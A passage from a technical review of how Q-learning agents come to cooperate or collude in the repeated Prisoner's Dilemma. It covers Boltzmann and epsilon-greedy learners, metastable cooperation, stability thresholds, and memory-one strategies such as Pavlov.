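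Compte also considers learners that are not identical. When both learners' highest Q-values, in units of payoff per round, lie between v and w, the estimated value of cooperation relative to defection rises for both learners if they take the same action and falls for both if they take different actions. The changes usually differ in size, so one learner switches before the other and a *disorganised phase* begins, in which they rarely cooperate together. This phase tends to make the learners' estimates similar again, after which they may resume cooperation at the same time. But mutual defection keeps lowering their Q-values in the meantime. If the phase lasts too long, the pair enters what Compte calls a Q-trap, where both prefer defection and exploring alone only confirms that preference.

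Cooperation depends heavily on the two learners changing their preferences together, as a version of the game with random payoffs shows. Each player draws either 0 or 5 in each round, and 5 is more likely when more players cooperate, but cooperating reduces a player's own payoff. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, pairs cooperated in 48% of rounds when both players always got the same draw, and in 5% when their draws were independent. Spells of cooperation were about equally long in both cases, but spells of defection lasted much longer with independent draws, because the two learners seldom regained their preference for cooperation at the same time.

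### When ordinary Q-learning is a good choice

A firm does not have to use ordinary Q-learning. It could test variants of its algorithm and keep the one that earns most. Compte models this choice with a single number, a bias b. A learner with bias b cooperates if

Q(C) + b > Q(D),

so b = 0 is ordinary Q-learning. Each player picks the bias that earns it the most in the long run, given the other player's bias. In the main example, α and ε are 0.5 and 0.1, the payoffs are again −0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5, and all pairs start in mutual defection. Compte tried biases from 0 to 0.08 in steps of 0.02 and simulated each combination 90 times for 10,000 rounds. Some of the results were:

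| Bias of player 1 | Bias of player 2 | Payoff of player 1 | Payoff of player 2 | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 16% |
| 0.04 | 0 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 74% |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 81% |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.89 | 19% |

Two ordinary Q-learners are not in equilibrium here. If one adopts a bias of 0.04, its payoff rises from 1.16 to 1.45, even though its partner gains more and sometimes takes advantage of it. The bias helps because the pair spends much less time in Q-traps. Compte finds two equilibria, one in which both players have a bias of 0.04 and one in which both have a bias of 0.06. The second is fragile because a player whose partner has a bias of 0.06 earns 1.81 with the same bias and 1.80 with 0.04, a small difference for averages of simulated runs.

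Ordinary Q-learning does well against a partner that is too lenient. Against a partner with a bias of 0.08, it learns to defect much of the time without losing the partner's cooperation, and it earns 1.89 while the partner earns 0.50.

Ordinary Q-learning can also be the best choice for both players when mutual defection is easier to escape. This happens with u = 0.5 instead of −0.5, because a player who cooperates alone gives up less. Over 10,000 rounds a bias was still advantageous, but over 100,000 rounds the only equilibrium was for both players to use ordinary Q-learning. Slow learning also weakens the case for a bias, because pairs then tend to stay in whichever phase they start in. A small bias may therefore change little, and the game may have several equilibria.

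Compte's players choose how lenient to be, and in the main example their self-interest leads to more collusion. By contrast, *Algorithmic collusion under competitive design* (2025) makes the level of exploration a strategic choice for the designers of epsilon-greedy learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and in its simulations this choice hampers collusion in equilibrium. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, find that seemingly collusive Q-learners compete harder when they explore more thoroughly, and that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit these Q-learners. A firm whose rival may switch to such an algorithm has less reason to rely on a learner that cooperates because its estimate of the payoff from defection is wrong.

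## Boltzmann learners at a constant temperature

Theorem 1 describes Boltzmann learners as the temperature goes to zero. Many researchers instead study learners at a fixed, fairly high temperature, such as T = 1. Since 2003, they have often used a smooth equation for the probability that each learner cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this equation predicts that two learners always settle at the same point, where both mostly defect. Ordinary Q-learners can behave very differently. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) simulated a pair that cooperated almost without interruption for about two million rounds, then stopped, and eventually began to oscillate.

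### An equation for the choice probabilities

The equation comes from *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts, 2003). The learners play and learn in ever smaller steps so that randomness averages out, as in Banchio and Mantegazza's later work on epsilon-greedy learners.

Suppose that learner A cooperates with probability x and learner B with probability y. On average, A earns wy + u(1 − y) by cooperating and zy + v(1 − y) by defecting. The advantage of defecting is therefore

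Δ(y) = (v − u)(1 − y) + (z − w)y,

which is positive for every y. With the conventional payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, it comes to 1 + y.

Now let A update both of its Q-values at every step. Each moves towards the average payoff of its action plus γ times A's highest Q-value. The γ term is the same for both actions, so it drops out of the gap G = Q(defect) − Q(cooperate), which follows

dG/dt = α[Δ(y) − G].

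The gap simply chases the true advantage of defecting. Under the Boltzmann rule, G equals −T ln(x/(1 − x)), and substituting this gives an equation in the probabilities alone:

dx/dt = −(α/T) x(1 − x) Δ(y) − α x(1 − x) ln(x/(1 − x)).

B's equation is the same with x and y exchanged.

Bloembergen and colleagues describe the first term as selection and the second as mutation. Without the second term, this is the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type becomes more common if it does better than the population average. Here the types are one learner's two actions, and their shares are the probabilities of choosing them. Selection always reduces cooperation, because defection always has the higher payoff. The second term comes from exploration and pushes x towards one half. Exploration grows stronger relative to selection as x moves away from one half, although both terms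 approach zero as x nears 0 or 1. Lowering T strengthens selection relative to exploration.

### The rest point

The learners come to rest where selection and exploration cancel, which requires

ln(x/(1 − x)) = −Δ(y)/T,

and the same for B. For the conventional payoffs, with x = y, this becomes

x = 1/(1 + exp((1 + x)/T)).

The cooperation probability appears on both sides of the equation, but repeated substitution solves it quickly. At T = 1, a first guess of 0.5 makes the right side 1/(1 + e^1.5) = 0.182. Substituting 0.182 gives 0.235, and the next values are 0.225, 0.227 and 0.227, so each learner cooperates in about 22.7% of rounds. As a check, cooperating then earns an average of 3 × 0.227 = 0.68 and defecting earns 5 × 0.227 + 0.773 = 1.91. With this difference of 1.23, a Boltzmann learner at T = 1 cooperates 22.7% of the time, which matches the solution.

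The same calculation at other temperatures gives the following.

| T | Chance that a learner cooperates | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 3.1% | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 1.29 |
| 1 | 22.7% | 1.63 |
| 2 | 33.9% | 1.90 |
| 10 | 46.3% | 2.18 |

As T falls, the rest point approaches mutual defection. As T rises, each learner's probability of cooperating approaches one half but never reaches it, because defecting always has the advantage. The learners earn more than the Nash payoff of 1 at every temperature, so they collude by the weak definition, but only because they choose at random so often. At T = 1, both cooperate in about 5% of rounds.

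This point resembles a Nash equilibrium between players who make mistakes. Each player responds to the other's actual behaviour, but chooses better actions only more often than worse ones, not every time. Game theorists call this a logit quantal response equilibrium, and people in experiments sometimes come close to it.

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, proved that the equation has exactly one rest point if the game has one Nash equilibrium and the learners have the same temperature. For the conventional payoffs, there is only one rest point with x = y because, as x rises from 0 to 1, ln(x/(1 − x)) rises from minus infinity to plus infinity while −(1 + x)/T falls, so the two curves cross once.

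They also proved that the learners reach this point from any mixed starting strategy. If the learners' positions are plotted using the logarithms of x/(1 − x) and y/(1 − y) as coordinates, the area of any region of starting positions shrinks as they learn, at a steady rate set by the sum of the two temperatures. A repeating cycle would enclose a region whose area stayed the same, so there can be no cycles, and in two dimensions the learners must then approach a rest point. Kianercy and Galstyan suspected that a 2006 study reporting cycles in such learners had mistaken slow convergence for cycles.

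### The values that wait for an update

The derivation has a flaw, which Michael Kaisers and Tuyls himself pointed out in 2010. It assumes that the learner updates both Q-values in every round, but Q-learning updates only the value of the action taken. At the rest point for T = 1, a learner updates its value for defection 3.4 times as often as its value for cooperation. A learner that nearly always cooperates may go hundreds of thousands of rounds without updating its value for defection.

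In Kianercy and Galstyan's derivation, each learner samples its actions for a short interval, averages the payoff from each action, and then updates all its Q-values together. They warned in a footnote that if a learner instead updates its Q-values as it plays, it will rarely update the values of actions it rarely takes, which may prevent convergence.

The assumption also removed the discount factor and the level of the Q-values from the model, and both turn out to matter. In ordinary Q-learning, the two Q-values do not receive the γ term equally often, so the discount factor does not cancel. The gap between them also does not follow an equation of its own, so a learner's probability of cooperating is not enough to describe it, and the model must also track how high its Q-values are.

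### Learners that do follow the equation

Kaisers and Tuyls kept the equation and changed the algorithm. In *frequency-adjusted Q-learning*, the learner takes larger steps for actions it chooses less often:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α min(β/Pr(a), 1) [r + γ max Q(a′) − Q(a)],

where Pr(a) is the probability of choosing the action and β is a small constant. Suppose that β = 0.01 and the learner defects with probability 0.95. It multiplies the step by about 0.0105 when it defects and by 0.2 when it cooperates. Multiplied by how often each action occurs, both come to 0.01 a round, so the two values move equally fast on average.

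The minimum caps the step's multiplier at 1, which keeps the learner from overshooting but also limits the correction. A learner that defects only once in 1,000 rounds would need a multiplier of 10, so its value for defection moves a tenth as fast as the equation assumes. The adjustment therefore fails when one action becomes extremely rare, as defection does in a long spell of cooperation.

The second algorithm is *batch Q-learning*, which Wolfram Barfuss, Jonathan Donges and Jürgen Kurths analysed in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018). The learners play K rounds without changing their probabilities, and each then updates every action it has tried, using that action's average payoff. With K = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. As K goes to infinity, every action occurs in every batch and the averages lose their randomness, giving a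 discrete-time version of the 2003 equation. The method also handles games with several states, so it can model learners that remember the previous round. Barfuss later found that the deterministic limit matched simulations well for batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not for smaller ones.

A learner that plays thousands of rounds between updates uses its data inefficiently. In *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit*, Barfuss (2020) therefore also proposed an algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, and showed that it keeps the main features of the batch version. The stored experience supplies data for the updates but does not let a learner base its next move on what its opponent just did.

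A third kind of learner, the *actor-critic*, follows the equation for a different reason. It stores its choice probabilities separately from its value estimates and gradually shifts the probabilities towards actions with higher estimates. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, derived the same combination of selection and exploration for such learners when their estimates adapt much faster than their probabilities. Even the estimates for rare actions then have time to become accurate before behaviour changes.

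With this equation, exploration can help cooperation if the game has more than one state. Geng and colleagues studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players' actions affect a shared environment. Exploration weakens strong preferences for defection, which helps keep the environment prosperous and makes cooperation worth more to patient learners. At an intermediate level of exploration, the defecting outcome disappears and learners can reach cooperation from any starting point. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such feedback, so exploration can only pull the learners towards choosing both actions with equal probability.

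### The corrected model

Goll and colleagues changed the model to fit the original algorithm. They replaced each random update with its average, taking into account how often it occurs:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α Pr(a) [average payoff of a + γ max Q(a′) − Q(a)].

The new factor Pr(a) is the probability that the learner takes the action and therefore updates its value. Banchio and Mantegazza's equations contain similar factors, but under epsilon-greedy exploration these are always 1 − ε/2 and ε/2. Boltzmann exploration has no such fixed minimum, so the worse an action looks, the more slowly its value changes. An estimate that is far too low can therefore persist for a very long time.

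In this model, describing a pair of learners requires all four Q-values, two for each learner. The model has the same rest point as the old equation, because multiplying the bracket by a positive number doesn't change where the bracket is zero. But it can change whether the learners reach that point.

Goll and colleagues tested it with the conventional payoffs, α = 0.01 and a constant temperature of T = 1. When γ was 0, simulated learners started along different paths from those given by the old equation but eventually settled around its rest point, with cooperation near 22.7%. They did not settle there when γ was 0.8.

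### Two million rounds of cooperation

In one run at γ = 0.8, the first learner started with Q-values of 1.1 for cooperation and −1.1 for defection, which gave it a cooperation probability of 0.9. The second started with Q-values of 0.4 and −0.4, which gave it a probability of 0.7. Both soon cooperated almost all the time and did so for about two million rounds. Then came a long phase in which one learner hardly cooperated, followed by oscillations that did not stop. The timing varies from run to run, so the two million figure is not an average.

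The cooperation lasts so long because the learner's estimated value of cooperating rises, while its estimate for defecting stays where it was when the learner stopped defecting regularly. With a discount factor of 0.8, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15, and a learner that cooperates all the time soon reaches that estimate.

Suppose that level is 3. The gap is then 12, and the learner defects about once in 163,000 rounds. When it does, it gets 5, and its value for defection rises by 0.14, which is 1% of the way to 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. This makes the next defection about 15% more likely. The waits between defections get shorter, but they still add up to more than a million rounds before the learner values defection as highly as cooperation.

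The old equation leaves out an effect of discounting. With γ = 0, mutual cooperation is worth only 3, so the gap between the two actions' values cannot grow nearly as large. Raising γ to 0.8 multiplies the value of the action the learner keeps taking by five and leaves the other action's value unchanged. If the temperature stays the same, the learner then almost stops exploring.

Goll and colleagues call this cooperation metastable and point out that an opponent could exploit it. If a program that always defects replaced one of the learners in the example, the other learner's value for cooperation would fall from 15 by only about 0.2% a round. It would take about 800 rounds to reach 3, and for most of that time the program would earn 5 a round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

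Some of the learners' Q-values may still be drifting when their actions appear to have settled, so Goll and colleagues recommend checking all the Q-values before calling an outcome an equilibrium.

### How the starting values matter

A learner's probability of cooperating depends only on the gap between its two Q-values. A learner with Q-values of 0 and 1 therefore behaves the same in the first round as one with Q-values of 20 and 21, and the old equation treats them as the same. In the corrected model, they can behave quite differently in later rounds.

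Goll and colleagues compared two starting levels at γ = 0.8. Some pairs went into the long spells of cooperation when the Q-values started around 0, the value of always receiving the lowest payoff, but none did when they started around 25, the value of always receiving the highest payoff. With such a high start, any action a learner tries returns less than its Q-value predicts. That value falls until the other action looks better and the learner switches, so the learner updates both values often.

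Banchio and Mantegazza's epsilon-greedy learners also started with high values, and many of them cooperated. High initial values therefore don't prevent cooperation under every exploration rule and set of payoffs.

Low initial Q-values can also lead to a long phase with little cooperation. In the run that began with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48, all four Q-values started close to 0. Both learners' values for defection rose faster than their values for cooperation, so both cooperated less, and the second learner's cooperation fell almost to zero.

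Against an opponent that always defects, the first learner's values approach 5 for defection and 4 for cooperation, so at T = 1 it still cooperates 27% of the time. Against this learner, the second learner's correct values are about 10.4 for defection and 9.1 for cooperation, which would make it cooperate 22% of the time. But the second learner updates its value for defection in nearly every round and its value for cooperation hardly ever. If its value for cooperation is still 2 when its value for defection reaches 10.4, it cooperates about once in 4,400 rounds and corrects only 1% of the error each time. In the simulated run, the pair stayed in this lopsided phase until about round 70,000.

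### Why the learners start to oscillate

The second learner cooperates more once its value for cooperation has caught up. This raises the first learner's expected payoff from cooperating, and raises its expected payoff from defecting even more. Because the first learner mostly defects, its value for defection also responds faster, and it soon almost stops cooperating. The second learner then earns much less. Its value for defection drops faster than its value for cooperation, so it cooperates still more. Later the learners switch roles, and the process repeats with a shorter period. Each learner is always adjusting to behaviour that the other has already begun to change, which reinforcement learning researchers call the moving target problem.

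At T = 1, this happens only if γ is above about 0.75. Below that, small disturbances die out and the learners spiral in to the rest point. At the threshold, the rest point becomes unstable and a stable cycle appears around it (a *Neimark–Sacker bifurcation*). In the model, two learners that start exactly alike still reach the rest point, but the slightest difference between them leads to the cycle. In an actual run, they cannot stay alike because each explores at random.

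One can find the threshold by hand from the corrected model. Start at the rest point, change one learner's Q-values slightly and change the other's by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Whether this difference shrinks or grows depends on the sign of

(1 − x)s(z − v) − xs(w − u) − x − (1 − x)(1 − γ), where s = x(1 − x)/T.

At T = 1, where x = 0.227 and s = 0.175, this comes to

0.542 − 0.119 − 0.227 − 0.773(1 − γ),

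which is zero at γ = 0.746.

The positive first term causes the trouble. If A defects a little more, B earns less from defecting, so B's value for defection falls and B cooperates more. That raises A's value for defection. If the learners updated both values equally often, A's value for cooperation would rise nearly as much and most of the effect would cancel. The last term pulls the value for defection back towards the correct level, and this pull weakens as γ approaches 1.

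Goll and colleagues found that the effect of the discount factor depends on the temperature. The formula gives these thresholds for the conventional payoffs:

| T | Rest point unstable for γ above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | never |
| 10 | never |

The rest point is least stable at moderate temperatures. This is because at high temperatures both learners keep updating both Q-values, and at low temperatures a learner at the rest point hardly reacts to small changes in its Q-values.

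Even where the rest point is unstable, learners may keep cooperating for longer than any practical experiment can run. At γ = 0.97, a pair that both started with a cooperation probability of 0.9 cooperated for as long as anyone could simulate. Permanent cooperation is worth 3/0.03 = 100 at this γ, so if the value for defection is still around 65, a learner defects about once in 10¹⁵ rounds. Goll and colleagues nevertheless showed from the equations that this cooperative state is not a rest point, because at any positive temperature a learner sometimes defects and its value for defection keeps rising slowly.

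### How this fits with the 2006 theorem

Goll and colleagues conclude that apparently stable cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a prolonged transient, whereas under Theorem 1 it is the lasting outcome for some payoffs. The two results rarely concern the same learners. The theorem assumes that α = 1, γ = 0 and T goes to zero, while the two-million-round run used α = 0.01, γ = 0.8 and T = 1. That run also used the conventional payoffs, which lie exactly on the theorem's boundary, so even learners that met the theorem's assumptions would not converge to cooperation.

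The results also describe different things. A rest point is a set of Q-values that would not change on average, while the theorem concerns the share of time that a random process spends in each of its states. With α = 1, a learner's Q-values never settle near an average, because each jumps to the latest payoff.

The payoffs 0, 1, 9 and 10 satisfy the theorem's condition. Defecting always earns a player 1 more in this game, so with T = 0.5 and γ = 0, each learner cooperates 11.9% of the time at the 2003 equation's rest point. The equation is wrong for learners as fast as a pair with α = 1, which cooperates more than 99.9% of the time because it leaves mutual defection much more easily than mutual cooperation.

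The learning rate α affects how a learner's estimate of the value of defection changes after it tries defecting. With α = 1, the estimate jumps to 10 but is back at 1 by the time the pair cooperates again, so the learner loses what it learned. With α = 0.01, the partner goes on cooperating after a single defection and the learner keeps most of what it has learned, so its estimate rises a little with each trial until defection looks better than cooperation.

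As with epsilon-greedy learners, the order of the limits matters. Comparing how unlikely the required mistakes are gives the right answer if T goes to zero at a fixed learning rate α, and a model like Goll and colleagues' applies if α goes to zero at a fixed T. Dolgopolov's finding that cooperation requires sufficiently fast learning is consistent with this.

Theorem 1 therefore survives, and so does the finding that cooperation was temporary in the 2025 simulations. Three broader claims need limits:

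- Convergence to the rest point, as Kianercy and Galstyan proved it, holds for learners that update all their values equally fast. It fails for ordinary Q-learners with conventional payoffs, T = 1 and γ = 0.8.
- The conclusion that cooperation is only a transient does not extend to all Boltzmann Q-learners, because at α = 1 and a low temperature some pairs cooperate nearly all the time in the long run.
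- Waltman and Kaymak wrote that a lower learning rate leaves the ability to cooperate essentially intact. Their simulations support this for 500,000 rounds, but not for the long run.

The third point affects the 48 Boltzmann pairs that were cooperating at the end of the 2006 runs with α = 0.05 and payoffs of 0, 1, 9 and 10. If a learner in such a pair valued cooperation at 9 and defection at 1, and the temperature had stayed at its final level of 0.498, the learner would have needed about 16 million rounds on average to discover that defection paid more. That is over thirty times the length of the run.

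It is unclear what such a pair would do after that. Goll and colleagues analysed only the conventional payoffs. By the formula above, the rest point for payoffs 0, 1, 9 and 10 at T = 0.5 is unstable even without discounting, so slow learners would probably not settle there. They might oscillate, or return to cooperation for another few million rounds. Finding out would require running the pair at a fixed temperature well past its first breakdown.

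## Learners that remember the previous round

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) compared Q-learners with different amounts of memory. Some kept their Q-values in tables, with separate entries for each recent history. Others used recurrent neural networks, which can in principle retain information from any earlier round. Every learner found the best reply to a partner that always played tit-for-tat. They all had difficulty when playing each other, and the learners with tables, longer histories and longer exploration did best. Waltman and Kaymak report that the learners without memory always ended in mutual defection.

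The 2006 inequality, w − v > 2(v − u), does not alone predict constant defection, because the conventional payoffs lie exactly on its boundary, where Boltzmann learners with a learning rate of 1 cooperate a third of the time. But Sandholm and Crites used a learning rate of 0.2 and let exploration fade. In the 2006 simulations with that learning rate and payoffs on the boundary, no pair was cooperating at the end under either exploration rule. If the 1996 learners played for conventional payoffs, one would therefore expect constant defection under either rule, though it would have been surprising for payoffs of 0, 1, 9 and 10.

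### The three equilibria

A memory-one learner's strategy consists of the action it values more highly after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. There are therefore 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and 256 ordered pairs of strategies for two learners. The table lists five of the sixteen.

| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only this player defected | After both defected |
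|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Lose-shift | defect | defect | defect | cooperate |

When both players use the same strategy and rarely explore, only the first three can be equilibria. Tit-for-tat cannot be one because a tit-for-tat partner copies the player's last move. If the player cooperated in the last round, the partner will cooperate next, whether it cooperated or defected in that round. The player's best action must therefore be the same in both cases, but tit-for-tat prescribes cooperation if the partner cooperated and defection if the partner defected.

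Pavlov's longer name comes from a rule of thumb, which is to repeat the last action if it earned one of the two higher payoffs, w or z, and otherwise switch. Suppose A and B are cooperating and B defects once by mistake.

| Round | Two grim-trigger players | Two Pavlov players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| 1 | A cooperates, B defects | A cooperates, B defects |
| 2 | both defect | both defect |
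| 3 | both defect | both cooperate |
| 4 | both defect | both cooperate |

In round 1, Pavlov player A gets u and switches to defection, while B gets z and keeps defecting. In round 2 both get v, so both switch back to cooperation. Two grim-trigger players stay in mutual defection until both happen to explore in the same round. Their cooperation is as fragile as that of the memoryless learners in the 2006 proof.

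Pavlov's forgiveness makes defection cheaper, so the players must be more patient. A player who defects against a cooperating Pavlov partner earns z and then v before cooperation resumes, instead of w twice. Pavlov is therefore an equilibrium, if exploration is rare enough, when

γ > (z − w)/(w − v).

For the conventional payoffs, the right-hand side is 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Grim trigger needs a discount factor of only one half in the same game.

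### Random fluctuations help

Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, asked how often memory-one learners adopt the Pavlov strategy. Their learners use epsilon-greedy exploration at a constant rate and update their Q-values with Expected SARSA. This method is closely related to Q-learning, but it values the next state at the average of its Q-values, weighted by the learner's choice probabilities, instead of at the highest Q-value. Barfuss and Meylahn studied two games with v = 0 and w = 1, one with u = −0.2 and z = 1.5 and the other with u = −0.25 and z = 1.25.

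They began by removing all randomness except the starting values. If each learner jumps straight to its best reply, at most 4 of the 256 strategy combinations lead to mutual Pavlov, whatever the payoffs, exploration rate and discount factor. Slower learners reach mutual Pavlov much more often. With γ = 0.99 and both α and ε below about 0.1, they did so from between 40% and 50% of random starts.

They then restored the randomness by letting learners update from finite batches of a few thousand rounds. The share of pairs playing Pavlov rose to over 80%, about twice the best share without noise. These runs used α = 0.3, at which more than half the starting values lead to permanent defection without noise, so the increase does not come from a more favourable learning rate. Learners that updated after every round could also end up cooperating almost always, but they needed on the order of a million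 rounds, ten times as many as the batch learners.

Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that fluctuations dislodge learners from always defect and grim trigger more easily than from Pavlov. During the runs, the shares of always defect and grim trigger first rose and then fell, while Pavlov's kept growing. However, exploration had to be moderate, since cooperation was low at ε = 0.3 and the learners took longer to reach it at ε = 0.03.

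They also suggest that Sandholm and Crites (1996) ran their experiments for too few rounds, with too little exploration, to see much cooperation. That may be right for some payoffs, but if those learners played for the conventional payoffs, longer runs could not have made Pavlov an equilibrium. The choice of payoffs can matter more than the length of the run. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Vassiliades and Christodoulou (2010) used an evolutionary algorithm that quickly found valid payoffs favourable to cooperation.

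### A proof for a learner that plays against itself

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that a memory-one Q-learner can move from always defect to Pavlov. Their proof covers *self-play*, in which both players choose their actions using the same table of Q-values. Only the first player's experience updates the table. The players always have identical strategies, but their actions can differ when one explores.

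The main experiments use payoffs of 1.8, 2, 3.6 and 3.8 with γ = 0.6. This is the game with payoffs 0, 1, 9 and 10 in other units, so it is a favourable case, in which even memoryless learners often cooperate. Without exploration, a learner that starts in mutual defection and prefers to defect after every outcome will reach Pavlov if its starting values meet these conditions:

- After mutual defection, its value for cooperating is above v/(1 − γ), the value of defecting for ever, but below (v + γw)/(1 − γ²), the value of alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Here that means between 5 and 6.5.
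- After mutual cooperation, its value for cooperating is between the value of alternating and w/(1 − γ), the value of cooperating for ever. Here that means between 6.5 and 9.
- Its value for cooperating after mutual cooperation is also above its value for defecting after mutual defection.

Suppose, for example, that after mutual defection the values start at 6 for cooperating and 6.5 for defecting, and after mutual cooperation they start at 7 for cooperating and 8 for defecting.

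1. Both players defect in every round. The value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 6.5 towards 5. When it passes 6, the learner starts to cooperate after mutual defection, which turns its strategy into lose-shift.
2. The players now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8 towards 6.5. When it passes 7, the learner starts to cooperate after mutual cooperation too, and its strategy becomes Pavlov.
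3. The players cooperate in every round, and the value of doing so climbs from 7 towards 9.

The starting values have to be optimistic about cooperation. In this example, a learner would stay in the alternating phase if its value for cooperating after mutual cooperation started below 6.5. Each change of strategy takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/α.

With epsilon-greedy exploration, the theorem is weaker than the paper's title and abstract suggest. The learner reaches "Pavlov or lose-shift" with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if ε and α are small enough. The proof bounds the number of exploratory moves in each phase and shows that so few moves cannot upset the order of the Q-values. But lose-shift players cooperate in only half the rounds, and their strategy is not an equilibrium. The theorem also does not establish how long the learner keeps a cooperative strategy once it has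 one. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, cooperation was more likely at lower values of α and ε. No run reached cooperation when the learner took the worse action 20% of the time (ε = 0.4 under the definition used for the earlier studies).

Bertrand and colleagues found the same progression in deep Q-learning, where a neural network replaces the table. Because a network's starting Q-values aren't set directly, they first trained it for 500 iterations against an opponent that chose at random. After this training, the network defected after every outcome, but its Q-values were still fairly high. It then played against itself as exploration decreased, and reached the Pavlov strategy after about 6,000 iterations.

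Self-play removes one of the main obstacles to cooperation, because players who share a table always switch together. Two separate learners would have to start cooperating after mutual defection at about the same time. If one switches early, it gets 1.8 instead of 3.6 and may soon switch back, which is why Compte's memoryless learners often failed to cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on both players switching together, and cite Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations as evidence that separate learners mostly find Pavlov as well.

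### Cooperation as a share of time

Two learners that keep exploring can leave any strategy they reach. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore measure the share of time that two separate learners spend in cooperative strategies. The learners use epsilon-greedy exploration, with α and ε held constant. Meylahn and Schäfer argue that firms' algorithms would have to keep exploring because markets change, and that the harm to customers depends on how long prices stay high as well as how high they are.

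They prove that, if α is small enough, the pair keeps returning to every combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy. Always defect is one such best reply, and so is Pavlov where it is an equilibrium. The proof requires extremely slow learning, with α below about 0.00003 at γ = 0.8 by their formula, while their main simulations use 0.1 or more. They conjecture that the share of time spent at each combination settles at a fixed value that does not depend on the start.

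Meylahn and Schäfer compare the gaps between Q-values to predict which strategy learners spend more time using. A learner changes its strategy when two of its Q-values swap order, and random fluctuations are most likely to cause this where the gap is smallest. They calculate the gaps that two learners would have if their Q-values were exactly right.

When both always defect, the gap is the same after every outcome. As ε approaches 0 it is v − u, the loss from cooperating alone for one round. When both play Pavlov, the gap is smallest after mutual cooperation and mutual defection, where it is

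γ(w − v) − (z − w).

The second term is the immediate gain from defecting, and the first is the discounted loss in the next round. Pavlov should be the more stable strategy when its smallest gap is the larger of the two, which requires

γ > [(z − w) + (v − u)]/(w − v).

With exploration at rate ε, the boundary becomes

γ > 2[(z − w) + (v − u)] / {(1 − ε)[(2 − ε)(w − v) − ε(z − u)]}.

More exploration and a lower payoff from mutual cooperation both raise the required discount factor. For payoffs of 0, 1, 9 and 10, the threshold is 0.25 without exploration and 0.31 at ε = 0.1. This table gives the thresholds for several games as ε goes to 0.

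| Payoffs u, v, w, z | Grim trigger is an equilibrium | Pavlov is an equilibrium | Pavlov is more stable than always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 9, 10 | γ above 0.11 | γ above 0.13 | γ above 0.25 |
| 0, 2, 9, 10 | γ above 0.13 | γ above 0.14 | γ above 0.43 |
| −0.2, 0, 1, 1.5 | γ above 0.33 | γ above 0.50 | γ above 0.70 |
| 0, 1, 3, 5 | γ above 0.50 | never | never |
| 0, 3, 6, 10 | γ above 0.57 | never | never |

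The third game is one of Barfuss and Meylahn's. Its threshold rises to about 0.90 at their ε of 0.1, but this is still below their γ of 0.99, which is consistent with their finding that Pavlov became more common over time.

Unlike the 2006 condition, this boundary depends on z, because it assumes correct Q-values, and the correct value of defecting after mutual cooperation includes z.

The boundary is a heuristic that leaves out α and differences in the size of the fluctuations. Meylahn and Schäfer tested it on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds each from different starting values. They used only settings in which the starting values usually no longer mattered by the end of a run, with α and ε from 0.1 to 0.2 and γ from 0.55 to 0.85.

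They scored the predictions with the macro F1 measure, which averages one score for cooperation and one for defection. Each score combines the share of predictions of that action that are correct with the share of its actual cases that the rule finds. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always makes the same prediction scores at most 0.5. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and moving it in any direction lowered the score.

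This result depends heavily on how cooperation is defined. For the scores above, Meylahn and Schäfer compared how much time both learners spent using the same strategy, for each of five common strategies. They counted Pavlov, always cooperate and lose-shift as cooperative, although lose-shift players defect half the time. Scores based on the learners' actions instead of their strategies had a wider range.

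| Cooperation means that | Macro F1 score |
|---|---|
| the learners mostly use cooperative strategies | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| both defect in less than half of rounds | about 0.95 |
| both cooperate in at least half of rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| both cooperate at least half as often as two Pavlov players would | 0.7 to 0.9 |

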